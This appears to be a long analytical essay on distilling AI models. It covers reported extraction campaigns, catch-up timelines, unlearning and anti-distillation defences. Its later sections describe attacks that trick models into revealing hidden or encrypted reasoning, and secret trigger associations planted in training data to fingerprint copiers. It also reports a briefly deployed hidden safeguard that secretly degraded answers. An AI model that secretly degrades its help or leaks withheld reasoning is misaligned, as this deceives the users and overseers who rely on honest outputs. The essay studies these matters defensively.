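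| Route | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| 7B → 0.5B | 0.714 |
| 7B → 3B → 0.5B | 0.772 |
| 7B → 1.5B → 0.5B | 0.773 |

The small model ended up closer to the reference text when it learned through an intermediate student than when it learned directly from the teacher. This doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, which limits how much information is available to the small model, not how much of it the model uses. If the result held for rivals in general, they would lose nothing by learning from a released student instead of the withheld teacher.

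This result is a weak basis for generalising. The task is narrow and repetitive, and the score measures resemblance rather than correctness. The students learned from token probabilities, which a rival normally can't get. The training method also gave a tenth of its weight to reference explanations, so the intermediate student was probably not the only channel.

A proper test could use DeepSeek-R1 and its students, since all their weights are public. The rival should come from a different model family than the student, so that subliminal learning through a shared base doesn't distort the result. The experiment would need four copies of the rival, shown here with the scores from the invented example.

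| What the copy trains on besides the rival's own data | Invented score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 |
| Outputs of the same student trained without the teacher | 52 |
| Outputs of the student | 58 |
| Outputs of the teacher | 64 |

The difference between 52 and 58 is what the teacher contributed through the student, and the difference between 58 and 64 is what the rival missed because the teacher was withheld. Without the second copy, an experimenter would attribute to the teacher everything the student had learned elsewhere.

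All four copies should have the same prompts and the same amount of training. The three that learn from another model should get equal amounts of text, in the form a customer would see, such as final answers with summaries. A second comparison should hold spending equal instead, because the same budget would buy fewer answers from a large teacher. Every copy should then go through the same RL, with tests before and after. The tests should include long tasks and score both single and repeated attempts. The experiment would also be worth repeating with a rival whose baseline is close to the student's, since withholding should matter most there, by the arithmetic.

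Whether the experiment can detect a difference depends on which student is used. R1 leads its 32B student by 7 to 9 points on AIME, LiveCodeBench and GPQA Diamond. At 60% retention, direct access to R1 would then be worth about 4 to 6 points more than access to the student. On GPQA Diamond, that difference is roughly 11 questions, which a single training run could easily gain or lose by chance. The 7B student is 28 points behind R1 on LiveCodeBench. At the same retention, the difference would be about 17 points, which a few repeated runs should be able to confirm or rule out.

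## What do known extraction campaigns and catch-up times show?

No one is known to have run that experiment on a commercial model, so the evidence about real rivals comes from the traffic that AI companies have found on their own models and from the dates when competitors caught up.

### Campaigns against Claude

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract abilities from Claude. The accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges.

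| Company | Exchanges | What the operators sought | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for use in RL, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | 1.2 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | 26 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use in long tasks | 100 billion |

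Anthropic gave no token counts, so the last column is an estimate. It starts from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which suggests that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. The column applies the same rate to the other two companies. Epoch AI also estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. If the rate is roughly right, MiniMax and Moonshot collected far more than that, and DeepSeek collected less. But DeepSeek used Claude partly as a grader, and a useful grade can be very short, so the number of tokens is a poor guide to how much Claude helped.

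Anthropic says that distillers also use its models to write tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. A rival's model trained on such tasks learns from its own attempts, so Claude's answers don't limit what it can learn.

The MiniMax campaign is the clearest sign that operators follow public releases. Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, and within 24 hours the operators had moved nearly half of their traffic to it, evidently because they expected its answers to be more useful. Anthropic also detected this campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so Anthropic could watch the whole process from data collection to launch. It published no estimate of how much the campaign improved the finished model.

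### Later campaigns

The next campaign was the largest that Anthropic has reported. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed it on Alibaba and dated it from 22 April to 5 June 2026. Only selected partners could use Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos Preview, throughout that period, so the operators apparently used weaker ones.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the report, all but one of the cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The exception involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) identifies it as a distillation case. ThePrint reports that Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns in this period to seven Chinese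 labs, including Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign to extract the reasoning that OpenAI's models produce but don't show to users. It began in the first week of July. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the activity grew until 24 and 25 July, when OpenAI saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted an extraction pattern. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully stopped the operation, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

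Sixteen thousand prompts is far fewer than MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, though a full reasoning trace is more useful to a rival than an ordinary answer. The figure counts attempts, and OpenAI did not say how many succeeded. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and said it was unclear whether the rest was connected. Moonshot had released its latest model, Kimi K3, in mid-July, so anything the operators obtained on the two busiest days came too late for that version.

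The broadest accusation came in September from three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development and say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

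The advisory also lists the American models each company copied, and the lists include both small models and flagships. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google distilled from an unnamed teacher, is on the lists for both DeepSeek and Moonshot. This is the closest the public record comes to showing the full chain from a teacher, through its distilled model, to a rival. But Gemini 2.5 Pro is on both lists too. If Pro was the teacher, the two companies could query it directly, and Flash's outputs would have mattered less.

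### Replies and the limits of attribution

Moonshot's best-known reply came from an employee, Randy Xian, after a White House adviser made the claim about Fable 5 in July. Xian pointed out that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 launched on 15 July, and wrote sarcastically, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Several AI experts also objected that officials had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs.

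Xian's dates are incomplete. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic began selling the model on 9 June, suspended it on 12 June because of a US export order, and restored it on 1 July. Moonshot therefore had about 18 days of public access to the model before K3's launch, three of them in June.

That is still far too short for pretraining a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, but fine-tuning is much quicker. Suppose Moonshot trained K3 on 4 billion tokens of Fable's text with all 3 trillion parameters active. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this would take about $7\times10^{22}$ operations. A thousand chips that each manage $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second would finish in about two days, or less if K3 activates only some of its parameters. Xian's argument shows that Fable can't explain most of K3's training, but it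 doesn't rule out that Moonshot used Fable at the end.

In July the Chinese government rejected the accusations and insisted that the country's AI sector had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). On 9 September the Ministry of Commerce replied to the three agencies that their claims lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

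The evidence for attribution varies. Anthropic expressed high confidence and described its grounds in general terms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with that company's product plans. It did not release the underlying records, so outsiders can't check them. Just Security notes that OpenAI gave a congressional committee a similar account of DeepSeek, which is useful corroboration, although OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek. OpenAI offered no technical evidence for its September accusation against Moonshot and cited security reasons for not saying more.

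The dates in the agencies' advisory are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek collected data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of source models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about seven months after R1. Later updates of V3 could have used GPT-5, but only after the stated period. This mistake is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details about which models were used to train which, though it doesn't discredit the whole advisory.

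Even a correct attribution shows only that a company queried a model. Some of the traffic may have had purposes other than training. The agencies report that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its ordinary software work. Training is the most likely purpose of most of the exchanges, given their scale and repetitive prompts, and a company wouldn't go to this trouble unless it expected a benefit. But no accuser has published scores for a rival model with and without the extracted data. Anthropic's statement that Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on American models is an assertion, and the company makes it while arguing for export controls on chips.

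### Timing the spread of Mythos

Dates offer an indirect way to estimate the benefit. If rivals catch up mainly by training on a model's outputs, they should do so a fairly constant time after its public release, however long the lab had the model beforehand. Other routes would follow other dates:

| How the ability spreads | Date that the rival's progress should follow |
|---|---|
| Training on public outputs | Public release |
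| Learning from the announcement that something is possible | Announcement |
| Leaks from selected partners | Start of partner access |
| Staff moving between companies | Internal development |
| The rival's own research and RL | None of these |

For most models these dates are too close together to separate. Mythos is unusual because Anthropic had an early version internally on 24 February 2026, announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and sold no model of that class to the public until Fable 5 on 9 June. Two Chinese models are possible end points.

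| Days from | To Kimi K3 (16 July) | To warning about GLM-5.3 (30 September) |
|---|---|---|
| Early Mythos Preview inside Anthropic | 142 | 218 |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview | 100 | 176 |
| First sale of Fable 5 | 37 | 113 |
| Return of Fable 5 | 15 | 91 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that K3 matched or beat the best American systems on several benchmarks. If Fable's outputs were the main cause, Moonshot caught up on those benchmarks in 37 days. Epoch AI uses three months as a plausible length for a large training run, so Moonshot must have done most of its training while Mythos-class models were unavailable to it. K3 is therefore evidence that a rival doesn't have to wait for the strongest model's public release to catch up.

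It is much weaker evidence against distillation in general. Throughout those months, Moonshot could have collected text from Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and other public models. It is plausible but unconfirmed that Mythos Preview helped train Opus 4.7 or 4.8. If it did, some of its influence was already publicly available through those models before Fable. Holding back one company's best model for two months removes only one source among many.

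GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, is the more interesting case because it involves hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). Fable 5 routes risky hacking requests to Opus 4.8, and Axios reports that it does the same with some requests that look like distillation. Z.ai would therefore have had trouble getting much of Mythos's best hacking work out of Fable.

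RL is a likely alternative, because a developer can check automatically whether an attack on a test system succeeds. Ordinary coding data may also have helped. The Frontier Model Forum warns that distilling advanced coding ability could increase cybersecurity risk, and the US agencies allege that Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. Ruberry's report gives no scores and doesn't specify which version of Mythos Anthropic meant. If Anthropic meant Mythos Preview, Z.ai matched it at most 176 days after its announcement, and Anthropic had a stronger model by then.

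We can't tell from these two cases which date matters most. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, estimated in an interview about K3 that China was roughly four months behind the United States. Counting four months from the first internal use of Mythos Preview gives late June, counting from the announcement gives early August, and counting from Fable's first sale gives early October. K3 arrived between the first two of these dates, and Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3 came shortly before the third.

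A better test would follow the leading Chinese open-weight models on one index and check whether they gained on Anthropic's models from April to June or only after Fable appeared. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would suit this. Epoch AI found that open models trail the frontier by a roughly constant time, but it published that analysis on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the analysis doesn't cover what happened afterwards. No known analysis uses dated scores on a common index to compare the two periods. Even with such scores, chance could still strongly affect the result, because there would be only a handful of model releases over a few months.

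Several other things could distort the result:

- **Partner access:** Selected organisations could use Mythos Preview from April, and there were reports of unauthorised access. Any leak would have begun on nearly the same date as the announcement, so timing can't separate the two.
- **Launch dates:** A company may finish a model well before releasing it. Kimi K3 appeared just before a large AI conference in Shanghai where Moonshot had a stand, and Moonshot may have chosen the date for that reason.
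- **Chips and RL:** A rival that obtained more chips or improved its RL that spring would have gained on Anthropic whatever Anthropic released.
- **Other American labs:** OpenAI and Google kept releasing models, and their outputs were available to the same companies.

### Other ways to catch up

Epoch AI's essay describes three ways a lab with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could stay close to them: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller lab more than it helps the leaders.

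Invention probably doesn't explain the short catch-up times. DeepSeek has notably reduced the computing it needs, but testing new methods takes many chips, and some methods work better at larger scale. The leading American labs also pay more, with early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning around twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs.

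Developers can reproduce each other's methods quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release despite limited public information. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less computing. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about $4\times10^{24}$ operations and speculates that o1 took ten times as many. Once a company has shown that something is possible, others put more effort into reproducing it.

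Anthropic announced what the withheld Mythos Preview could do two months before it sold anything comparable. It kept the outputs from rivals but showed them that the goal was within reach. The AlphaFold case also shows that followers can catch up in a few months by rebuilding an idea, so a short lag alone isn't a sign of distillation.

However, large labs also read smaller labs' papers, and researchers move between large and small labs in both directions. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Epoch AI therefore doubts that copied methods and staff movement are enough to make up for a tenfold difference in computing power.

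Training on a leader's outputs seems the most promising of the three, because it mainly benefits the follower. Epoch AI's evidence is patchy. Distilling R1 into Qwen models cut the pretraining compute needed severalfold on GPQA Diamond and by several orders of magnitude on MATH, so either result alone would mislead. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe. The essay estimates that distillation cuts the compute needed severalfold across a broad range of abilities, which is probably not enough to close the tenfold gap.

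A simple model translates such savings into months. Suppose a follower has a fraction $f$ of the leader's computing, gets $e$ times as much from each unit, and the effective computing of both grows by a factor $g$ each year. The follower's lag in years is

$$L = \frac{\ln\big(1/(fe)\big)}{\ln g}$$

With $f$ at 0.1 and an assumed $g$ of 10, the follower trails by 12 months if it has no efficiency advantage. The lag falls to 6.3 months if $e$ is 3 and to 3.6 months if $e$ is 5. Brockman's four months would correspond to an $e$ of about 4.6, within the range Epoch AI considers possible for distillation. But $e$ also includes copied methods and the follower's own ideas, so we can't tell from the lag how much of the advantage came from distillation.

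MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the company behind the Z.ai brand, use much more computing for experiments than for their final training runs, according to Epoch AI. This counts against the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' development, because they would have less need for those experiments if they could simply copy the leaders. Reasoning models also generally need large-scale reinforcement learning, for which a follower has to build its own training tasks and systems.

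Epoch AI tentatively attributes the steady lag to a fairly steady gap in computing. It expects export controls and the boom in American data centres to make it hard for Chinese labs to narrow the gap in the next two or three years. Tang Jie, whom the essay identifies as Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap with American AI may be widening.

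## Can a lab limit what its student passes on?

If training on a leading lab's outputs helps rivals catch up, the lab can try to slow them without withholding its best model. It can leave an ability out of the student it sells, so that nobody can copy that ability from the student, or make the student's outputs harder to learn from. Both methods usually make the student less useful to ordinary customers too.

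### Leaving an ability out

A lab could leave out an ability by removing everything about it from the training data, but it would have to find nearly all the relevant text among trillions of tokens and then train a model on what remained. Unlearning, in which the lab trains a finished model to stop showing the ability, takes less work. However, it tends to hide the ability without removing it, and a few steps of fine-tuning can bring it back.

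In 2025, a group of researchers found that distillation can make unlearning last. Their central experiment used models that they had trained from scratch:

1. They trained one model on everything and another, the oracle, on data that left out an unwanted subject.
2. They trained two students to match the oracle's outputs. One began as a copy of the model that had seen everything, and the other began with random parameters.
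3. They fine-tuned the oracle and both students on the unwanted subject and measured how fast each one learned it.

After step 2, both students behaved almost exactly like the oracle, so no one could have told them apart by testing their behaviour. In step 3, the student that began as a copy of the full model quickly recovered the ability. The student that began with random parameters had never had the ability, so it learned it about as slowly as the oracle did.

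This suggests a method called unlearn-and-distill. The lab applies ordinary unlearning to a model, then trains a fresh student on that model's outputs. The student learns what the model still shows and not what it hides. Training a completely fresh student is expensive, so the researchers also developed a cheaper version, UNDO, that reuses part of the original model:

1. Apply an ordinary unlearning method to the full model.
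2. Copy the result and damage the copy by mixing random noise into its parameters.
3. Train the damaged copy to match the undamaged model's outputs until it works well again.

In simplified form, the noise step turns the parameters $\theta$ into

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\,\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise. With $\alpha$ at 0, the hidden ability stays in place. With $\alpha$ at 1, nothing of the original model survives, and the lab is back to training a fresh student. Values in between save computing but give less protection.

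The researchers tested UNDO mainly on artificial language and arithmetic tasks. At its strongest setting, it produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60–80% as much computing. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, which would be 1.5 billion tokens for a model trained on 15 trillion. UNDO also made unlearning more durable on a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction.

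One of the researchers later gave a more cautious personal view. Training spreads an ability across parameters that also serve other purposes, so there may be no easy way to remove it reliably from a finished model. Removal seems to require damaging the model, but damage may not be enough, and the amount needed probably depends on the model's size, how long it trained and the ability in question. The lab would still have to check that the ability was gone by trying to teach it again. A lab could instead confine an ability to one set of parameters during training and delete them later, but it would have to decide in advance what it might want to remove.

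The same researcher sees distillation as a good opportunity because labs already do it to save money. A lab with a withheld teacher would have spent much of the extra 60–80% anyway. But two common practices could undo the benefit. Maverick learned from ordinary training data as well as from Behemoth's probabilities, and a student trained that way could relearn the ability from the data. Mistral made its Ministral students by pruning the teacher, so they began with many of the teacher's parameters, much like the student that relearned quickly.

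Resistance to relearning matters most when the lab lets people download or fine-tune the student. A rival that sees only the student's outputs can't fine-tune it to recover a hidden ability, so it can copy that ability only by finding prompts that make the student use it. The experiment also implies that a rival with a different base model would learn only the behaviour it saw, not the hidden ability.

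Anthropic deliberately limited the cybersecurity abilities of Opus 4.7, which is the closest known commercial example of leaving an ability out. No known public account explains how the company did this, how much ability the model lost or whether fine-tuning could restore it.

Anthropic left Fable 5's cybersecurity abilities in the model and blocked access to them. Without the safeguards, the model scores far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing exploits. Anthropic found that with the fallback to Opus 4.8 in place, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic can lift the block for selected defenders, whereas removing an ability from the model also takes it away from security staff who want to test their own systems. In both cases, a rival may still develop the ability through its own RL, as Z.ai may have done with GLM-5.3.

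### Making outputs harder to learn from

A lab can't leave out coding or mathematics, because customers pay for them. Several research groups have instead tried to produce answers that are useful to read but poor to train on. *The Distillation Game* describes many of these methods with one formula. Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the teacher writes the output $y$, and let $v(y)$ be how much a student would gain from training on it. The defended teacher writes $y$ with a probability proportional to

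$$p(y)\,e^{-\lambda v(y)}$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives more protection but moves the text further from what the teacher would normally write. The provider doesn't know which model a rival will train, so it estimates $v$ with a proxy student, a small model that stands in for the rival's.

As the teacher generates text, antidistillation sampling estimates how training on each possible next token would change a proxy student's performance on a task. It then lowers the probability of the tokens that would help the student most. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) compares this method with raising the teacher's temperature, a cruder way to make its text worse to learn from. When the teacher was equally accurate under both methods, students trained on text from antidistillation sampling did significantly worse.

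In a talk also called *Antidistillation Sampling*, one of the method's developers described an example in which the teacher was 80% accurate and the students' accuracy fell from 62% to about 45%. The teacher's solutions looked mostly reasonable but contained odd fragments, such as computer codes in a problem about schoolchildren and money. The speaker conceded that someone trying to copy the teacher could probably get around the method with filters.

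**Product of Experts.** *The Distillation Game* proposes a cheaper defence that treats an output as valuable if the teacher finds it much more likely than the proxy student does. The formula then becomes a weighted product of the two models' probabilities:

$$p(y)^{1-\gamma}\,q(y)^{\gamma}$$

Here $q$ is the proxy student's distribution, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the defence. In the example about Australia's capital, the teacher gives "Canberra" 87% and "Sydney" 12%. Suppose the proxy student gives them 30% and 65%, with 5% for "purple". With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the defended teacher would write "Canberra" 63% of the time and "Sydney" 34%. The defence hides some of the information that is in the teacher but not in the proxy, and customers are often paying for that information.

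**Students that adapt.** Earlier tests assumed that the student would train on every output equally. *The Distillation Game* considers an adaptive student that estimates how much each worked solution would help it on a set of held-out problems. The student then multiplies each solution's weight by $e^{\eta v}$, where $v$ is the estimated benefit and $\eta$ controls how strongly the student favours useful solutions. This weighting is almost the mirror image of the defence and requires no further queries to the teacher.

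The teacher in the experiments was a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests. The ordinary student gives all solutions equal weight.

| Test and defence | Teacher | Ordinary student | Adaptive student | Time to generate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
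| GSM8K, Product of Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1× |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.9× |
| MATH, Product of Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the ordinary student's score by 23 points and the teacher's by only five. The adaptive student lost about five points, the same as the teacher. Product of Experts did slightly better, lowering the adaptive student's score by seven points and the teacher's by six. On MATH, the adaptive student lost only about two points under either defence, which could be partly chance with three runs each. A real copier could also rewrite solutions, choose better questions or ask for more answers, so these results probably overstate how well the defences work.

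Customers would get slower answers as well as less accurate ones. The delay from Product of Experts should shrink for a large commercial model, because a small proxy adds relatively little computation. If customers can see the reasoning, its quality matters too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded solutions on how easily a reader could check each step. Those written with Product of Experts scored much closer to the undefended teacher's solutions than those written with antidistillation sampling did.

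In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) let the teacher solve a problem normally, then had another model rewrite the solution so that a student would learn less from it, while keeping the answer correct and the text coherent. To find good instructions for the rewriting model, they had a language model propose some, trained proxy students on the rewritten solutions, and used the results to propose better instructions.

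The best instructions reduced students' accuracy to below 20% on both GSM8K and MATH, a drop of up to 61.3% compared with training on the original solutions. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the rewriting model also corrected mistakes. A frontier lab probably wouldn't see this gain. The rewriting model was much larger than the teacher (120 billion parameters versus 7 billion), but a lab protecting its strongest model has no stronger one to correct its errors. The lab would also have to pay for the rewriting.

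Ma, Yeoh and colleagues tested two kinds of adaptive student, one that paraphrased the rewritten solutions before training and one that gave more weight to key steps. Both did even worse than students trained on the rewritten solutions as they were. But the paraphrasing tool dates from 2021, and a copier could use a modern language model to turn each solution back into a clear one. *The Distillation Game* also tested a rewriting defence. Weighting the solutions by their estimated value helped the student in those tests, and the rewriting sometimes greatly reduced the quality of the reasoning. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues didn't train any students with RL after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues showed that this extra training can erase a defence's apparent effect.

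Rewriting can also help a lab prove that a rival copied its model. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues hid an arbitrary association in 10% of the solutions, so that a student trained on them would respond to a secret trigger. With five questions, they identified an 8-billion-parameter Llama student every time and never wrongly flagged a model that hadn't been trained on the solutions. They needed 20 questions to identify a smaller Llama student almost as reliably. If the association survived a rival's later training, it could supply the kind of evidence that the public accusations against Chinese labs have lacked, though it wouldn't prevent copying.

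**Teachers trained to resist distillation.** A lab can also build the defence into the teacher. DOGe retrains the teacher's final layer to make its token probabilities as different as possible from a proxy student's. This doesn't slow text generation, but Ma, Yeoh and colleagues report that the text is sometimes unnatural, the teacher becomes less accurate, and the lab can't change the strength of the defence without retraining. According to *The Distillation Game*, DOGe's developers did not test it against an adaptive student. A lab can more easily limit the other methods to suspicious accounts, which would spare most customers the drawbacks if the lab could identify those accounts reliably.

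### What providers have deployed

Commercial providers mostly hide or summarise useful text, detect suspicious requests and close accounts. No major provider is known to use antidistillation sampling or a similar method on its ordinary traffic.

Anthropic has summarised Claude's reasoning by default since Opus 4. With Fable 5, it began to summarise connector text as well, which is the comments a model writes between tool calls. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the company's document, the small model Haiku 4.5 shortens and paraphrases any of these comments that are 50 to 500 tokens long.

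For customers, this means that only the text at the end of a turn is certain to be in the model's own words. In *Fable 5 as an agent*, a developer who found this out after an application behaved strangely complains that customers can't turn it off and that Anthropic's documentation didn't mention it. O'Shei objects to hidden reasoning more broadly, because a model's reasoning is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, and hiding it can delay someone from stopping a destructive action.

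Fable 5's detectors send suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, as they do with hacking requests and risky requests in biology and chemistry. Fable 5 notifies the user when this happens. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the detectors leave more than 95% of sessions unaffected. Anthropic is not known to have published a separate figure for distillation.

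The fallback withholds the stronger model only when a request looks suspicious. A copier then gets the weaker model's answer, which is still useful as training data. The fallback should therefore matter most where the two models differ most, as they do in hacking. Javaheri and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a rival tried to use Fable 5 to improve its own model's hacking abilities and apparently failed because of the cybersecurity safeguards.

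The detectors also flag harmless requests. Osmani describes Fable 5 sending a question about someone's favourite lobe-finned fish to Opus, apparently because it was classified as biology. Detecting distillation may be even harder, because a single request for a proof looks the same whether it comes from a mathematician or from someone trying to distill the model.

At launch, Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard against requests for help developing frontier language models. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it would limit the quality of the help without telling the user, for example by altering the prompt or the model's internal activations, rather than hand these requests to another model. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected, and Anthropic reversed the policy within two days, according to *AI Waves 13*.

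AI Brief's *Anthropic reverses Claude Fable's invisible anti-distillation guardrail* (2026) describes the hidden safeguard as a response to distillation, but Anthropic's original wording listed distillation among the cases that users would be told about. A hidden safeguard is still relevant to distillation because secretly worsened answers could spoil a copier's training data, whereas a copier can recognize and discard answers from a visible fallback. Antidistillation sampling and trace rewriting also depend on changing answers without the copier noticing. The objections to Fable 5's safeguard, including that it could corrupt evaluations and legitimate development work, would also apply to these methods.

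**Protecting hidden reasoning.** Showing only a summary of a model's reasoning gives little protection if copiers can get the original. Some providers return the reasoning in encrypted form so that a customer's software can send it back with the next request. Javaheri and colleagues describe an attack that sends the encrypted reasoning to a cheaper model from the same family and tricks that model into writing it out. OpenAI says the operators of the July campaign against its models also manipulated the models into reproducing their reasoning, without breaking the encryption.

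O'Shei describes two changes OpenAI has since made to its systems. Classifiers now check whether a model is putting hidden reasoning into the instructions it sends to outside tools. And if someone edits an earlier message, OpenAI's interface drops the reasoning that followed it, so the person can't ask about it in a new context. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a machine-written Chinese brief, reports that the success rate for extracting reasoning from the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9% in tests with six attack models.

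A copier would use whichever route worked better. If every attempt had the average chance of success, collecting 100,000 reasoning traces would have taken about 185,000 prompts before the changes. Afterwards it would take about 11 million, or 60 times as many. That is slightly fewer than the 13 million exchanges in the MiniMax campaign against Claude, so the changes alone wouldn't stop a campaign of that size if OpenAI failed to notice it. But DoNews reports that OpenAI has been banning thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, and a campaign 60 times as large is much easier to notice.

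These are OpenAI's own tests of attacks it knew about, and someone may invent a better attack. The figures measure only the theft of exact reasoning. Someone copying the model can still train a student on its answers and summaries, although in OpenAI's earlier experiment, students trained on summaries did worse even after RL.

### Anthropic's test with real students

A better test of a defence is to train a student on the protected outputs. Javaheri and colleagues cite one such test, in section 5.1.1 of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it meets two conditions:

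- the attacker collects about 10,000 or more transcripts;
- training on them clearly improves a model on high-risk tests in which it acts as an agent, covering coding, hacking and biology.

Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts of real use to test how much its summaries of reasoning and connector text reduced what the models gained from the training. The summaries clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. A bug also weakened the connector-text summaries on one service for a few days after Fable 5's launch.

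This test is closer to a real rival's situation than the mathematics experiments are, because it used a commercial model's outputs and tasks that rivals care about. The summary gives no scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the defences removed a tenth of the benefit or nearly all of it. Javaheri and colleagues include it among the tests that stopped before RL. The defences could therefore protect less than Anthropic measured, particularly if a copier rebuilt full solutions from the summaries.

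Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any defence applied to one answer at a time can stop a capable copier without making the answer less useful to everyone else. They see more promise in defences that look at many related requests together, but copiers spread their requests over many accounts, and providers seem to detect most campaigns only after they have begun. Anthropic's definition sets a low threshold, so a provider would have to react quickly. Even DeepSeek's campaign, the smallest of the three that Anthropic reported in February, involved about 15 times as many exchanges as the threshold.

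### Does withholding still add anything?

Defences reduce how much a rival learns from a model's outputs, while withholding the teacher limits how good those outputs can be. The earlier invented example, with a teacher at 80, a student at 70 and 60% retention, can show how the two interact if we assume that defences halve retention to 30%.

| What the lab sells | Final score of a rival that starts at 40 | Final score of a rival that starts at 65 |
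|---|---|---|
| Teacher, no defences | 64 | 74 |
| Student only, no defences | 58 | 68 |
| Teacher, with defences | 52 | 69.5 |
| Student only, with defences | 49 | 66.5 |

Selling a defended teacher helps the weaker rival less than selling an undefended student does, but it helps the stronger rival slightly more. Defences also halve the gain that either rival misses when the lab withholds the teacher, from 6 points to 3.

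More generally, with $B$, $S$ and $T$ again standing for the scores of the rival's baseline, the student and the teacher, defences on the teacher protect as much as withholding it if they cut the rival's retention by the fraction

$$\frac{T-S}{T-B}$$

This is 25% for the weaker rival and 67% for the stronger one. Defences can therefore replace withholding fairly easily against a rival that is far behind, but not against one that is close behind. Nobody has published the measurements needed to work out how large the reduction is for a commercial model.

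The arithmetic also depends on the defences working as expected. If someone finds a new way to extract reasoning, every model on sale may be exposed until the provider fixes the problem, but a model that customers can't query isn't exposed. Withholding a model also restricts access to abilities the lab hasn't yet recognised as dangerous, while Fable 5's fallback applies only to the subjects its detectors are built to detect.

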